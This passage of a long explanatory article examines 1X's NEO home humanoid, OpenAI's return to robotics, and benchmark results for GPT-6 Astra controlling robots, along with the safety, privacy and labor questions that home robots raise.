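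OpenAI stopped its robot research in 2020, but this time it kept the staff and said it remained committed to general-purpose robots. As of 14 November 2026, it had not announced a new robotics budget or said whether the data laboratory and prototype work would change. The demonstration planned for 2027 will be a better test of its commitment than its organizational structure.

### From portfolio company to competitor

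The OpenAI Startup Fund's 2023 investment in 1X kept people close to OpenAI in touch with a robot maker at little cost. At the time, OpenAI had no robotics team for 1X to compete with. By the time the two companies discussed an acquisition in 2025, OpenAI was hiring hardware engineers and collecting data on robot arms. Buying 1X could have given it a humanoid and its designers. According to the earlier article on OpenAI's humanoid discussions, OpenAI would have "a lot of catching up to do" unless it made some large acquisitions.

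After the talks failed, OpenAI continued to recruit people who could design a whole robot, including its joints. The failure may have led OpenAI to build its own hardware, or it may already have been doing so while it negotiated. The timing is consistent with either explanation, because OpenAI was advertising for mechanical engineers by September 2025 and the month in which the talks ended is unknown.

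The two companies are not yet competing for the same customers. 1X is starting with homes, while OpenAI intends to start with infrastructure and has no robot on sale. In the long term, Altman's personal robot for everyone would be a direct alternative to NEO. The companies may compete sooner for engineers and parts. The fund's stake in 1X does little to prevent this competition.

After the November reorganization, OpenAI could also become a supplier. If its general-purpose models can control many kinds of robot, it could sell 1X and other manufacturers access to them, whether or not its own humanoid succeeds. 1X would then have to decide whether to rely on a company that plans to compete with it, a choice similar to the one Figure faced in 2025, when it ended its collaboration with OpenAI.

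1X is investing heavily in video models to control NEO. OpenAI, once advertised as 1X's partner, started 2026 with a similar idea, but by November it no longer treated this as the main route to capable robots. OpenAI's change of method raises a question about 1X's approach but doesn't prove it wrong. A small robot maker can't train a model like GPT-6 Astra and may do better with a system built around its own machine.

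## What does 1X add to the debate over giving frontier AI a body?

1X builds both a robot, NEO, and the AI that runs it, and wants to train that AI in people's homes, so the company is a useful test of several arguments about frontier labs and robots. The test has produced few results so far because NEO is not known to have reached a customer. Most of the recent evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running other companies' robots.

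### How commentators read the 2023 investment

In the Fortune article *Altman vs. Musk*, Meyer (2023) treated the deal as something new for OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman and Elon Musk to feud over. Musk's company Tesla had been promising a humanoid called Optimus since 2021, and Meyer thought the investment could bring OpenAI into indirect competition with it. Hege Nikolaisen, 1X's communications manager, told Meyer there was "no explicit rivalry right now" but expected one in the long term.

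Landymore, in Futurism, saw OpenAI's investment in 1X as a step towards replacing workers. OpenAI's Brad Lightcap had praised 1X for "augmenting labor", which Landymore called a thinly veiled reference to robots taking people's jobs. He also suspected that 1X was presenting its humanoid as a body for OpenAI's language models.

A third reading is that the stake was an inexpensive option on robotics, which OpenAI had left. Later events fit this reading best. Over the next three years OpenAI worked with Figure, hired its own hardware staff and discussed buying 1X, as a company might if it wanted to stay informed and decide later. The term "option" is loose, though, because the stake apparently carried no right to buy 1X, and a venture fund may simply have wanted a profit.

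The other two readings were partly right. OpenAI now plans a humanoid that could compete with Tesla's, but it is building the robot without 1X. Its models have also been given bodies, though these are mostly robot arms made by other companies.

### Must the maker of the AI also own the robot?

A robot's body limits what its AI can learn, and 虎嗅's article on OpenAI's robotics job advertisements gives several examples. Slack in a gear changes the errors a robot hand makes in millimeter-precise work. A motor that weakens as it heats up can spoil a movement that worked two hours earlier. A company that makes its own robots can change the part, while one that buys finished robots has to train its AI to cope with these faults.

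The owner of the robots also gets the recordings of what they did and where they failed. If OpenAI only sold models, much of that data would stay with its customers. Figure gave a similar reason for dropping OpenAI in 2025. 1X has taken the same approach, training its models on recordings of its own robots.

Guanya Shi's comment that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem" supports the opposite view. Shao says that, on this view, running a robot is one more use of a general-purpose model, like the coding and legal tools that companies already build on such models. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams (2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*) that it is "totally possible" for one large model to both reason and move a robot well.

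The best-known evidence for this view comes from RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as packing canned food into a bin or stacking colored blocks in order. A scene holds nine objects on average, and a task takes about two steps. Each instruction has a default, a vague and a specific version, because robot policies are often sensitive to wording. The policy π0.5 emptied a bin in 9 seconds when told to "take all the bananas out of the bin" and in 20 seconds when told to "take the bananas out", but it never finished when told to "empty the grey bin".

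On 14 October 2026, NVIDIA researchers published Astranomy, a study that tested GPT-6 Astra on these tasks without training it further as a robot policy. 宋 reports that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, against 51% for Lakeside, a specialized policy. Astra reached that score inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which kept a running record of the work and gave the model tools. Astra scored 66.3% when it produced the movements directly, so Codex accounted for more than a third of the lead over Lakeside. Vague instructions made little difference when Astra used Codex, according to 虎嗅's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026).

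Other teams have run Astra on versions of the same benchmark. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study by the Chinese AI company SenseTime and other institutions, gave it either the standard number of steps or ten times as many. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026), Pikus, Saunders and colleagues adapted the tasks for a two-armed robot and compared Astra with ZAP, a much smaller model they had trained in simulation at the video-generation company Luma AI.

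| Test on RoboLab-120 | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, as reported by 宋 | Astra with Codex | 74.8% |
| NVIDIA | Astra, direct control | 66.3% |
| NVIDIA's comparison | Lakeside, a specialized policy | 51% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | Astra, standard steps | 57.1% |
| Same study | Astra, ten times the steps | 69.2% |
| Pikus and colleagues, two arms | Astra | 72.2% |
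| Same study, two arms | ZAP | 74.0% |

Astra's score varies by almost 18 points depending on the set-up, so 74.8% reflects the whole system, not just the model. The software that connects the model to the robot, often called a harness, can matter even more on real machines. Pikus and colleagues had Astra attempt ten tasks three times each on a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts with their harness and about 11 of 30 with another.

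Astra does much worse when a task needs precise contact. In tests by RoboCurve, it put blocks in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but solved a puzzle that required careful fitting in only 2 of 20. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that it averaged 22.48% on another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo, about three points above the best public policy. It still almost always failed some tasks that specialized policies could often do. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that it also struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand while turning an object.

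Simulation hides other weaknesses. Astra often succeeds by noticing a mistake and trying again, and in a simulator each new attempt takes only time and computing. A real robot might break a glass on its first attempt. When the SenseTime team moved to real machines, safety and mechanical limits made it harder for Astra to raise its success rate by taking extra steps.

It is also slow. 虎嗅's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that a single decision took 18.56 seconds in one test, and that Astra once took four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder. The article also mentions a BMW production line where a part has to be loaded every 37 seconds.

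For these reasons, many robot companies now combine the two kinds of AI. The general-purpose model plans, a smaller policy turns the plan into movements, and a fast controller keeps the machine steady. 第一财经's *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (2026) found several Chinese companies building harnesses around Astra while continuing to improve their own models. At IROS, a large robotics conference, in September 2026, most people reportedly expected this division of labor. About a third thought language models would eventually solve everything, and the rest thought they never would. That count comes second-hand from an investor, so it is only a rough guide.

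On this evidence, a company can supply a robot's planning without owning the robot, but it probably needs to work closely with whoever makes the body and the fast controls. OpenAI's behavior is consistent with that, since it was advertising for gear designers in the same month that it released Astra.

NEO already has a similar division, with a language model outside the robot and the Redwood policy inside it. 1X could therefore buy a better planner without giving up control of NEO's movements. ZAP's results suggest that 1X may not need to buy one from a frontier lab. ZAP also succeeded in 29 of 30 real attempts, averaging 146 seconds and $0.29 per task, against 397 seconds and $4.87 for Astra. It started from an open 27-billion-parameter model, which is still far larger than Redwood and needs a powerful processor outside the robot.

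### Does AI need a body to become generally capable?

Børnich's case for having robots learn from their own successes and failures in homes is mainly about what robots need. The internet has little of the data he wants, because videos rarely record how hard a hand pressed, how a joint was bent or how much a surface slipped. Homes also vary more than test tables do.

While he led 1X's AI work, Eric Jang said that OpenAI was building systems to manipulate digital information and that 1X was building "a general-purpose A.I. for manipulating physical information (atoms)", as Meyer reported. Jang presented the two as parallel projects and did not say that OpenAI's would fail without a body.

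OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020, betting that its AI could do without a body. Astra is strong evidence that OpenAI was right. OpenAI built it as a general-purpose model, and later it proved able to control robot arms. One OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm, and the picture improved with each attempt. Williams links this ability to a jump in spatial reasoning, which also showed in the 3D models Astra could design on a computer.

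Pikus and colleagues looked more closely at what a model can learn without a body. Before they trained it, the open model behind ZAP identified the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. For example, it would stop the gripper above an object or specify a position the arm couldn't reach. The researchers then trained it on 40 simple simulated tasks, with no recordings from real robots, and the share of correct commands rose to 85%. So this model already had most of the understanding it needed, and it learned to move from a simulated body.

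That is a problem for the claim that robots must learn from real-world data, at least for tabletop tasks with grippers, but it is weaker evidence about homes. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra had trouble working out how unfamiliar mechanisms operate, where to place its body to use them, and whether it had finished a task. Studying recorded demonstrations raised its success on one set of humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, but the benefit shrank when new tasks differed from the recorded ones. The paper recommends that future tests let robots gain experience on the job, which is close to what Børnich plans for NEO.

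AI therefore doesn't seem to need a body to become capable at a wide range of work, including some physical work. It is not yet known whether AI needs experience in real homes to do housework reliably, and 1X is one of the companies that could find out. The argument that AI can do without a body would be weaker if OpenAI had trained Astra on any of the robot-arm recordings it began collecting in 2025.

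### Has NEO reached customers?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a NEO being delivered to a customer. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that the robot would reach the first American homes at the end of 2026. On 9 October, Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still described it as available for pre-order. Six days later, TIME's *1X Neo* (2026) listed it among the year's best inventions, but this is not evidence that anyone has received one.

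A Russian article published later that month, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* ("Humanoids have finally arrived in apartments, but with one awkward catch", 2026), describes a robot that still needs a human operator and is already on sale, though a robot can go on sale long before it ships.

NEO therefore has no safety record in customers' homes, good or bad.

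### What new risks arise?

1X mainly addresses the risk of physical harm by giving NEO a light body, with a soft polymer structure under a washable cover. Its motors move the joints by pulling on tendons, which can keep the limbs light and let them give way when they hit something. The hands can also sense touch and control how hard they grip, according to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026).

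These features should make a collision less dangerous, but the figures come from 1X, and there is no known independent test of what happens when NEO hits a person. The danger also depends heavily on speed. A 30-kilogram robot carries about 29 joules of kinetic energy at the listed walking speed of 1.4 meters per second, and would carry about 577 joules, almost 20 times as much, at the listed top running speed of 6.2 meters per second. Mchunu, who lists both speeds, notes that there is little independent confirmation of the running speed. A low speed limit indoors might protect people as much as the soft cover does.

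A soft body also can't prevent a bad decision. NEO could move gently and still put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. The evidence from 1X's own robots shows only small errors, such as misjudged reaches by NEO that could knock over a glass.

Astra's more worrying failures occurred on other machines and in simulation. It lost track of changes it had caused, such as leaving a refrigerator open, and it could not reliably recover from mistakes with lasting consequences. If a child walks up to the robot while the general-purpose model spends many seconds processing, a faster system has to stop the arm. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that robots would probably need a small onboard model in any case, because the internet connection can fail.

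Any robot with a similar planner would probably make similar mistakes, but nobody has shown this with NEO. These studies measured whether a robot completed its task, not whether it would refuse a dangerous one, so a high score doesn't show that a robot is safe.

To study robot control as a safety question, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, has had Claude control a robot dog and a drone since August 2025. The team wants to find out when Claude can run a robot from start to finish. According to 虎嗅, it regards robot skills as a by-product of general progress, much as hacking skills were. If so, careful design by one manufacturer solves only part of the problem. 1X can make NEO soft, but anyone can connect a capable model to an arm like the one that painted the bridge, which cost a few hundred dollars.

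NEO's reliance on remote operators creates a privacy risk because they can see and hear what happens in the home. 1X's safeguards are the owner's approval of each session and the light on the robot's ear.

This kind of consent protects the owner better than it protects anyone else. A guest or a child has not approved the session and may not know what the light means. The owner's choice is also less free if NEO can't do the chore without an operator.

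Better AI would reduce the need for human operators, but the camera images might still leave the house. Astra is too large to run inside a robot, so a NEO that used it would have to send pictures to a data center repeatedly during a chore. In the real-robot tests by Pikus and colleagues, Astra took about 19 turns to finish one tabletop task. A model that ran entirely on the robot would not need to send pictures to a data center.

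**Labor.** 1X's clearest case of a robot doing a paid job is EVE's night patrols. Because one operator can watch several EVEs, a company could patrol the same buildings with fewer guards. NEO is a less clear case because most housework is unpaid, although a cheap and capable NEO would compete with cleaners and home helpers. While operators still run NEO, it mainly moves the work to someone elsewhere, possibly in a country with lower wages.

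General-purpose models are not yet cheap labor. At $4.87 for 397 seconds of work, Astra costs about $44 an hour, and it is much slower than a person. By the same calculation, ZAP costs about $7 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the robot, but the difference shows how quickly the price could fall. Landymore's worry was premature in 2023, but it is easier to take seriously now.

If most robots come to depend on a few general-purpose models, the companies that own those models will have power over robot makers and over the machines in people's homes. One faulty update could affect many kinds of robot on the same day. According to 虎嗅, investors already ask whether a general-purpose model could replace the robot-AI company they are about to fund. Some commentators expect OpenAI to dominate robotics.

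ZAP's results are a reason to doubt that this is inevitable, since a small team using an open model matched Astra on the tested tasks. A robot maker that trains its own AI, as 1X does, also gives buyers an alternative. But making both the robot and its AI concentrates power in a different way, because 1X would control the robot, its software and the recordings from inside the home. And if SoftBank completed its purchase, 1X would belong to one of OpenAI's largest investors.
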